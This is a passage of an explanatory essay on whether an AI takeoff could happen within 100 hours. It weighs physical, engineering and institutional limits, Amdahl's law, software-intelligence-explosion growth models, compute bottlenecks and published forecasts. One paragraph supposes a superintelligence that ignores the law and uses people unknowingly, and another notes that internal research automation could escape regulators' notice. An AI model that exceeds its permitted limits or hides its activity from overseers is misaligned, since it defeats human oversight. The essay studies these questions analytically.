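The laws of physics apply to every mind, however intelligent. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented on Vinge, pointed out that we can therefore rule out some futures without knowing anything about superhuman psychology. For example, nobody can send a signal faster than light, and some computing problems have no efficient solution on any computer that we know how to describe. But the speed of light hardly restricts what can happen on Earth in 100 hours, since light can travel half the Earth's circumference in about a fifteenth of a second. The limits on energy and heat are tighter, but finding out when they start to matter takes detailed calculation.

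*Present engineering* covers the methods and machines that people have now. Ordinary concrete, for instance, takes about 28 days to reach its standard strength, but no law of physics requires a building material to set that slowly, and builders already use faster mixes. These limits delay a change until someone finds a better method. They can still rule out a particular deadline, because someone must first develop, test and manufacture that method. If that takes three months with the tools available at the start, nothing that depends on the new method can happen in the first 100 hours.

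*Institutions* include laws, contracts, budgets and the habits of organisations. The delays they cause have no natural minimum, since a government can grant a permit in an hour or hold it up for ten years. They can block a project completely for as long as people enforce them, but they restrain only those who obey or get caught. A superintelligence that respects the law might have to wait for a planning inquiry, but one that ignores it might go ahead without permission. More's argument from cooperation wouldn't apply in the same way to a superintelligence that ignores the law, though it would still need some people to work for it, knowingly or not, until it had machines of its own.

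A single delay can involve more than one kind of limit. Suppose that doctors want to know whether a new drug keeps more patients alive for five years. An ethics board takes several weeks to approve the trial, which is an institutional delay. The doctors then have to wait five years for the result, but no law of nature requires the whole wait. A blood test taken after one month could replace most of it if the test predicted five-year survival. Doctors would first have to show that it did, which would also take years unless they already had records from earlier patients. So intelligence could shorten later trials much more than the first one.

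The 1998 contributors disagreed about how much institutions matter. Hal Finney imagined laboratories producing new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and foresaw a "social shear" in which some people push ahead, others hang back, and the rest try to hold society together. Hanson answered that economic growth had long worked this way, with more ideas available than people could implement. Anders Sandberg, who studied the future of technology, noted that new technologies had been spreading through society faster and faster, but that even advanced factories need time for reconfiguration and testing. He doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field at once, since it would lack the specialists. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. An AI that combined all the specialities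 would weaken this argument, though it would still need a nation's mines, workshops and laboratories.

In his exchange with More, Kurzweil argued that institutions could hardly slow progress. He said that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the long-run trends, and he compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. But he was defending steady exponential growth. He believed that computing power was then doubling every year, and at that rate it increases by only about 0.8 percent in 100 hours. He and More disagreed about whether society could hold back the surge, but neither predicted overnight change.

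More's argument rests mostly on engineering and institutional delays, and little on physical laws that could make rapid change impossible. It is a good argument against a material transformation within 100 hours that starts from today's machines, but a much weaker one for his claim that the old rules would last for years, because he never estimated how long any of the delays would be.

### Amdahl's law

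A formula from computing makes step 3 of More's argument more exact. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps only with the part of a job that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any project in which some steps get faster and others don't. If *p* is the fraction of the original time that can get faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets, the speed-up of the whole project is

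S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A three-year project might spend 10 percent of its time on waiting that can't be shortened, such as for materials to arrive or cells to grow. The other 90 percent (*p* = 0.9) is thinking, which an AI does a thousand times faster (*s* = 1,000). The overall speed-up is then S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, so the project takes about 3.6 months instead of three years. Making the AI a million times faster would hardly help, because even infinitely fast thinking can't raise the speed-up above 10.

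The answer is very sensitive to the share of physical time. The table gives the results for a three-year project when the thinking becomes a thousand times faster:

| Irreducible share of the original time | Speed-up of the whole project | New length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 18 months |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 3.6 months |
| 1% | 91 times | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 2.2 days |

The AI could finish the project within 100 hours only if the share of the work that it cannot speed up were below about 0.3 percent, or some 74 hours out of three years. That seems very unlikely for building a new factory but quite possible for proving a theorem or rewriting a program, which is why More's concession about pure reasoning matters so much.

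Amdahl's law treats the physical share as fixed, but an intelligent planner can reduce it. Suppose the 3.6 months consist of nine twelve-day rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the one before. A better scientist might learn as much from three well-chosen rounds, which would take 36 days. She could also run several experiments side by side if she had enough laboratories. But if she needs even one twelve-day round, the project can't finish in 100 hours. Defenders of a hard takeoff therefore need to show that the project can do without slow experiments, or that quicker ones can replace them.

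The calculation can also underestimate how long physical testing will take, because fast thinking may turn up new things to test. If a thousand new designs need the same wind tunnel, engineers will have to test them in turn.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed recent version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to become extremely powerful, but he rejected the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, because there are limits on building hardware and running biological experiments. He asked how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, just as economists ask how much extra output a farm gets from one more worker when it has only so much land.

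He listed five possible limits. The outside world has its own speed, since cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Some fields lack data, so a brilliant physicist without a bigger particle accelerator may have little to work on. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. People impose constraints through laws, habits and their unwillingness to be harmed or to change. The laws of physics also set limits that nobody can get around.

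Amodei's list improves on More's because it also distinguishes short-term limits from long-term ones. He expected the limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first. Over time, he expected intelligence to get around more and more of them, except for physical laws. For example, AI could help people invent faster experiments, build instruments that gather the missing data or improve the clinical trial system.

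Amodei's best-known estimate was that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up, which is also the limit Amdahl's law sets when a tenth of the work cannot be sped up. Amodei reached the number by judgment rather than by measuring how biologists spend their time, so the match does not confirm his estimate. But the estimate shows how someone can believe in vastly superhuman AI and still expect its effects on medicine to take years.

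### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguished inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and from adopting those products and slowly reorganising work around them. A laboratory can make rapid progress on methods while the later stages are limited by how fast people and organisations change.

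Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings and workers' jobs around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people have good reason to demand testing and regulation. They also argued that developers of such systems often have to learn from real use, as the makers of self-driving cars did over many years on the road.

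Their argument is strong for AI that people use as a tool, but it's less clear that it applies to AI that could run the factory itself. The owners in the electrical example had to retrain their workers and wait for old machines to wear out. A new competitor with AI managers and robot workers could skip both, though it would still have to build the factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted a limit of this kind. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they wrote with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", a demanding version of artificial general intelligence. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Their remaining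 disagreement is mostly about whether such a system will arrive soon, which we can't determine from the history of electricity.

### Friction in the present record

Software is a useful test of what slows change, because it requires no construction or living cells and can be delivered at once. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which the gains from AI shrank at each step between writing code and people using the software. They found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

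Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much faster releases could get from faster coding alone. If we treat the two figures as speeds, coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, which is what we would see if coding made up about 36 percent of the work of getting a release out. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent if everything else stayed the same. The calculation is loose, since 180 percent is the top of a range and more activity doesn't always mean more useful code. But it fits the view that reviewing, testing and deciding what to build have become the bottleneck.

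Businesses have also adopted AI gradually. The share of American firms that use it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, it would take almost five more years for half of all firms to be using AI. This is not a forecast, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and faster later.

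Both sets of figures support More's claim that organisations take time to absorb a new technology, even one they can download. But the figures describe AI systems whose work people direct and check. A superhuman system might also review, test and plan, which would speed up more of the work and could remove most of the gap between coding and releases. It would affect downloads less, because they depend on how much new software people want.

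The Census figures are even less informative about a takeoff inside a few AI companies. A company could use AI to improve its own AI without selling it to other firms, and the adoption rate would stay the same.

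## The reply that software can improve on machines already built

In 1998 More granted that advances which need only reasoning might escape the delays he described. Many people who still expect a fast takeoff build on that concession. They reply that an intelligence explosion concerns minds, that an AI's mind is software, and that better software needs no new factory. A company that learns how to get twice as much work out of its existing chips can install the improvement the same day. On this view, a lack of factories and power stations needn't delay the arrival of a superintelligence, though it may limit what the superintelligence can build.

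The reply therefore supports only a fast capability takeoff. Researchers now call this process a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

### How the loop works

Suppose that an AI company's systems can do all the work of its researchers. The company runs these systems on some of its chips, and they propose changes to the algorithms, write the code, test it and keep whatever helps. If they find a way to run the same AI with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If they find a way to train an AI to the same level with half the computing power, the company can still use the full amount and get a better researcher. In both cases, the next round of research starts with more or better AI researchers, without the company buying more chips.

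*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent account of this loop. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because AI systems are quickly getting better at AI research, and a company can use an improved system for further research almost immediately. Better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

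Damien Sullivan pointed out in 1998 that older technologies had feedback loops too. According to Chan and colleagues, AI may be different because it could take over more and more of the research until each improvement speeds up all of it. They also ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically, so it seems reasonable to expect that many more researchers, working faster, would speed it up, though the comparison does not show by how much.

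### Chips that are already there

The size of the first jump depends on how many suitable chips exist when the software is developed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. In that situation, a great many such systems can run as soon as the first one exists.

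Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument they found in Vinge, Moravec and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In this argument, cheap processors will exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades and the right software will follow within about two decades more, so human-level AI will arrive before 2060. But if software is the bottleneck, computers will keep getting cheaper until it arrives. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg concluded that an early singularity is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

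For example, suppose a human-level program arrives when one copy needs an entire supercomputer. Its owner can afford only a few copies, and further growth has to wait for more or better chips. If the same program instead arrives twenty years later, and the price of computing has halved every two years, the same budget buys about a thousand times as many copies on the first day. Slow progress in software today could therefore make a later takeoff more abrupt, so a delay does not always make a soft takeoff more likely.

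The current stock of chips is very large by this measure. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

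The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, which may be too optimistic. It also counts chips that now serve customers, so a company that moved them all to research would lose the income they bring in. An overhang is a one-time gain. Once every suitable chip is running an AI researcher, further growth on the same chips has to come from better software.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

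In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other parts of AI development that don't require new hardware. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories.

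The loops have very different delays. A company can copy new software to its data centre within hours. A new chip design has to be manufactured before it can be used, even if an existing factory can make it, and expanding production eventually requires more factories. Only the software loop could plausibly complete many rounds within Vinge's 100 hours.

But the slower loops still matter if the takeoff lasts longer. The software loop will eventually run out of improvements, because a given chip can do only so much work however good the program is. If that happens before AI is far beyond human level, the takeoff would continue at the speed of chip design and then of construction. Software could therefore improve explosively for several months without producing a superintelligence.

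### Growth on a fixed stock of chips

A small model shows what the software loop needs in order to accelerate. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, doubling *A* doubles the effective research staff.

This has two opposite effects on the growth rate of *A*. More researchers make it higher, by an amount that depends on a number λ (lambda). If λ is 1, twice the staff works twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, it works only about 1.4 times as fast. But researchers have by then used up some of the easier ideas, which makes the growth rate lower by an amount that depends on another number, β (beta). If β is 1, the same staff improves *A* at half the previous percentage rate after *A* has doubled. Together,

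growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant that depends on the number of chips and the productivity of each researcher. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the one before, and growth accelerates. If they are equal, *A* grows at a steady exponential rate. If β is larger, every doubling takes longer than the last.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this type of model to the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain why technology can keep growing steadily even though ideas get harder to find. In Jones's model, a growing population supplies more researchers. In the AI version, better software does, so each improvement directly increases the number of researchers looking for the next one. Human population growth doesn't depend as directly on the latest discovery.

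To compare the model with Vinge's 100 hours, we have to choose how much improvement counts as a takeoff. A convenient choice is ten doublings, which make *A* about a thousand times larger. With λ − β = 0.1, ten doublings take about 7.5 times as long as the first, so the first must take about 13 hours for all ten to fit in 100. With λ − β = 0.5, they take about 3.3 times as long, and the first can take 30 hours. The last column below instead starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace.

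| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First doubling needed for ten in 100 hours | Ten doublings if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.23 times | 3.3 hours | 11 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 hours | 3.75 years |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times | 13 hours | 2.8 years |
| 0.39 | 0.76 times | 25 hours | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 30 hours | 15 months |

Feedback of this strength changes the answer by a factor of two or three compared with steady growth. The starting pace matters much more. If λ − β is between 0.1 and 0.5, a hard takeoff would require the first doubling to be between 110 and 250 times faster than one that takes 4.5 months, or about 3,290 hours.

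It's also unclear what a thousandfold gain in *A* amounts to. Ord points out that a model which measures efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion of labour, which may not be an explosion of intelligence. A thousand times as many researchers of the same ability would be closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong superhumanity. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. This seems fair if they know how to become more intelligent. But nobody has measured how many doublings of efficiency separate a human-level AI from a greatly superhuman one, and if it takes thirty rather than ten, the first doubling must be even shorter.

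### How quickly software improves today

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing needed to train a program to classify images as well as AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, had halved about every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

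Chan and colleagues take the 4.5-month estimate for training efficiency from later work by Ho and others. They also cite much faster falls in the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the task. At those rates, the price halves every 3.8 months at the slowest and every 37 days at the fastest. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall, so software alone has improved more slowly.

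We can't conclude from these numbers that progress is accelerating, because they cover different tasks and different parts of AI development. They still give a useful idea of how far current rates are from meeting Vinge's definition. Even 37 days is about thirty times as long as the longest first doubling in the table. But these rates come from mixed teams of people and AI systems, and the argument is that full automation would change them.

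### From the present pace to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues work through what could happen after full automation. They take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate the returns to research in three subfields of AI. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

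The calculation assumes that λ and β don't change, that AI has automated every research task, and that neither compute nor data limits the research. Real progress must also slow as software approaches its physical limits.

The estimates of λ and β are quite uncertain. Acceleration depends on whether their ratio, λ/β, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90 percent interval includes values below 1. They counted researchers by who had published papers on a subject, which misses people who didn't publish and people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. Chan and colleagues also warn that computing power grew quickly during the same years, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on larger machines. The transformer, for example, which is the design behind most current language models,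 helps much more at large scale than at small scale. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true ratio could be higher.

The average λ of 1.40 is another reason for caution. It implies that twice as many researchers work about 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Ord notes that Jones's model puts λ at 1 or below for that reason. If we reduce λ to 1 and keep β at 1.01, the acceleration disappears. That correction may be too severe, since historical growth data tend to give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone. If we set λ to 1 but keep the ratio, β falls to about 0.72. Progress then still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

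The estimate of 17 months may also be too long. It starts from today's pace, as if the automated workforce were at first no more productive than the human one, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 20 million researchers. If a company with 5,000 researchers suddenly had the equivalent of 20 million, its workforce would have doubled about twelve times. If each doubling made research only 50 percent faster, because the newcomers got in each other's way, the company would work about 130 times as fast. The first doubling of *A* would then take around 25 hours, which is within the range that Vinge's hard takeoff requires.

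This is probably the strongest argument that a transition could take hours, starting from the present numbers, and it is consistent with the growth model. But it requires all 20 million researchers to arrive at once. Companies are automating research task by task, so some of the speed-up will already have happened by the time AI can do the last task. The new researchers would also run on the same chips they need for their experiments. How much this would slow them is the most disputed question about the software loop.

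### The time each round takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, as though each gain in efficiency immediately went into finding the next one. Ord argues that this leaves out the *generation time*, which is how long one round of improvement takes. An AI that designs a better training method doesn't get cleverer until someone uses that method to train a successor. Revising the software through which a model uses its tools may take only seconds, but a better method for the main training run takes months to put into effect, and a new technology for printing chips takes decades.

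Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time (how long each round of improvement takes) shrinks toward zero fast enough. Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings, which Ord traces to Solomonoff in 1985, meets this condition. But if no round can take less than a day, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and growth stays finite however much each round adds. Ord thinks some minimum like this is very likely. He pictures progress that speeds up while machines replace people in the improvement process, continues at a very fast exponential rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as software nears its limits.

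A hard takeoff requires only a large enough finite improvement within 100 hours, so the length of each round determines how much that round has to achieve. If a round takes ten hours, ten rounds fit, and each has to double *A* to give a thousandfold gain. If a round takes two days, only two fit, and each has to multiply *A* by about 32. Chan and colleagues report that the longest training runs can now take three months or more, and three months is about 22 times as long as Vinge's takeoff.

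They suggest getting around this by improving an already trained model without starting again, or by making training more efficient so that it reaches a given level sooner. More efficient training would shorten rounds considerably. After nine doublings of training efficiency, a three-month run would take a little over four hours if the developer only wanted to reproduce the same model. But a developer who wants a better model has to use some of the gain to increase ability, which leaves less for speed. Ord expects repeated small improvements to a finished model to run out quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. A takeoff in hours would probably need a way to make large improvements without a long training run, and nobody has shown that one exists.

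The supply of training data could also slow some rounds. Chan and colleagues note that the internet is not producing text fast enough to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI research depends less on this supply, because a program can make a change, test it and learn from the result without more human writing. An AI that learned mainly this way might get much better at AI research than at biology, where tests take longer. Its abilities would then be uneven, at least for a while, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the takeoff had finished.

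### What the forecasters expect

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers producing it. They found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort had grown, which is enough for an explosion in their model. The first systems that can fully automate AI development could then create dramatically more advanced ones "within months", even with fixed computing power.

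Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their model has three main uncertain inputs: how much research speeds up when AI first automates it, how returns to research change after that, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They ran the model many times with different values for these inputs, and guessed there was about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years' worth. They measured a year of progress at recent rates, which include gains from additional computing power.

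The third input, the limit of software, is the hardest to estimate. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's and asked reviewers to check the result. In a discussion with readers, one of them called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions, so 20 percent may be too low for the more extreme case.

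*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a faster sequence, in which a company has AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by around the end of that year. In December 2025 the group replaced the underlying forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which separates the automation of coding from the automation of "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Once both are automated, progress accelerates only if AI systems improve their research taste quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Depending on its inputs, the model can produce a takeoff lasting months or many years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for the length of tasks that AI can complete. This rate affects when a takeoff might begin more directly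 than how long it would last.

Many machine learning researchers also take an intelligence explosion seriously, but over a longer period. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53 percent of respondents to a 2023 AI Impacts survey thought an explosion at least 50 percent likely. The survey defined it as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI had automated most research and development. Respondents judged whether this argument was broadly correct, so they could agree and still doubt that such automation would happen soon.

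| Forecast | What has happened by the end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI progress is ten times as fast | About 17 months |
| Forethought, 2025 | Dramatically more advanced AI | Months |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | More than three years of AI progress (about 60% likely) | Under a year |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | From superhuman programmer to superintelligence | About nine months |
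| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Technological progress is ten times as fast | Under five years |

These periods have different starting points and ends, so they can't be ranked from slow to fast, but all are much longer than 100 hours. Nine months is about 65 times as long and falls in the unnamed gap between Vinge's hard and soft takeoffs. If "years" means at least two, the proportional midpoint between 100 hours and a soft takeoff is about 55 days, so forecasts of several months are nearer to soft. People who make these forecasts usually describe the change as extremely fast because they are comparing it with ordinary technological change, which takes decades, or with the time a legislature needs to pass a law.

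Vinge's other test, whether there is any warning, could give a different result. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. Some companies voluntarily publish figures on this, but existing reporting laws either don't properly cover internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies have to report. Regulators could therefore miss the first several months of a nine-month takeoff, leaving them little more time to respond than Vinge feared.

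## Whether AI research stalls without more computing power

Better software doesn't require new factories, but researchers usually find it by running experiments, which take chips and time. A company whose AI systems think of a thousand improvements in an afternoon still has to test them to find out which ones work. Many people who doubt that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion expect automated researchers to spend most of their time waiting for results.

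### Waiting for results

Hertling agreed with Naam in 2014 that a hard takeoff was unlikely, partly because testing improvements would be slow. He imagined an AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs 10 hours of training, an hour to see whether the intended ability has improved, and another hour to check that nothing else has got worse. Testing the ideas one after another would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, and the AI could test only eight of them in Vinge's 100 hours.

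Hertling thought that an AI this large could run few tests in parallel. With 125 times as many computers, it could test 125 ideas at once and finish all 1,000 in 96 hours. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, a chain of 20 tests takes ten days however many computers the AI has.

Smaller tests would also help. Suppose a test on 1 percent of the computers is enough to show whether an idea is promising. The AI can then run 100 tests at once, get through all 1,000 ideas in five days, and spend another five days testing the best ten at full size. If its judgment is good enough to discard 900 ideas untested, and only three of the rest need a full test, the whole round takes two days.

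So with better choices, one round of improvement could fit into a hard takeoff, though perhaps not several. Hertling's ten hours of training is also much shorter than today's longest runs, which take three months or more. Like Ord's account of generation time, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the strength of the feedback from the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity.

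### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists use a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Let *L* be the amount of research labour, *K* the computing power available for experiments, and *Y* the pace of software progress, and set all three to 1 at their present level. Then

*Y* = (0.5*L*^ρ + 0.5*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace computing. If ρ is below zero, each input needs the other. When *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to nothing, and *Y* can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*, which has no cap. There is no cap when ρ is above zero either.

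The third column below applies the formula to the previous section's example, in which 20 million automated researchers multiply a company's research labour by 4,000. The last column shows how long the first doubling of software efficiency would then take, if a doubling takes 4.5 months today.

| ρ | Highest possible speed-up | Speed-up with 4,000 times the labour | First doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
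| −1 | 2 | 2 | 68 days |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 | 26 days |
| −0.2 | 32 | 13 | 10 days |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 27 | 5 days |
| 0 | No cap | 63 | 52 hours |
| 0.6 | No cap | About 1,300 | 2.6 hours |

Ten doublings fit into 100 hours only if the first takes no more than about 13 to 30 hours, depending on how strongly progress accelerates. With 4,000 times the labour, that requires ρ to be a little above zero. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited number of researchers would need about 103 hours for the first doubling. A bottleneck that strong would rule out a hard takeoff on today's chips, but software efficiency could still double in ten days.

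Tom Davidson used this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to state an objection by the research institute Epoch AI, and then argued against it. Epoch had cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, it could never run more than about six times as fast as today on the same chips. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speedups of between about 2 and 100 times.

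The formula gives labour and computing equal weight, an assumption that matters nearly as much as ρ. If a company spends its money well, each input's weight equals its share of the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Giving labour a weight of one-third and computing two-thirds lowers the cap from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from 1,024 to about 58 at ρ = −0.1.

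### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks the economists' estimates are much too low for AI research. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one there instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times.

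Davidson also argues that bottlenecks weaken over time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers may have no work for half of them, but its owners can eventually redesign it to use them all. This may be why long-run growth fits a ρ close to zero. He suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might redesign the process of AI research in days or weeks.

Although the extrapolation argument is a good reason to distrust a low cap, it doesn't support a high one. Davidson's case for a high cap rests on what an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could do. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, remove waste from every part of the system and come up with better ideas to test. They might also find a way to improve AI that uses few large experiments, and they would need only one such approach to work. He considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat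 implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a lower cap.

Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite this shortage, software improvements alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold (about 17 doublings) in under a year. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

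### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between labor and computing power in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method uses the fact that computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a company can easily substitute computing for researchers, it should respond by buying much more computing per researcher. If it needs them in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change. Economists measure the strength of this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ above 1 corresponds to a ρ above zero.

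Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, in two ways. The first takes the amount of computing as the research input and gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. On this estimate, labour can easily replace computing, so a fixed supply of computing does not cap research progress.

In the second estimate, the input is the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive over the decade, even though computing became cheaper, because the largest models grew so quickly. Here σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

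The same 27 observations are consistent with researchers and computing power being almost fully interchangeable or not interchangeable at all, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right, and they warn about the data. Headcounts include people who do no research. They estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

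That last assumption is a particular problem for the second version, which was meant to test how companies respond when the number of large experiments they can run changes. Under the assumption, that number never changes. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data so closely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A different ratio would not by itself change either result, but one that changed over the years could change both.

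Whitfill and Wu also worked out what each case would mean for an explosion. If ρ is below zero, the pace can rise towards the cap, but it keeps accelerating after that only if a fixed human staff could have produced accelerating progress without AI, which they find fairly implausible. If ρ is zero, there is no cap, but progress may still slow down. In the growth model of the previous section, software accelerates when λ, the return to extra researchers, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With ρ at zero and computing fixed, only labour's share of λ counts. The averages in that section were λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so if labour and computing have equal weight, λ effectively falls to 0.70 and each doubling takes longer than the last. Labour's weight would have to be above 72 percent for progress to accelerate.

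### Whether the experiments must be large

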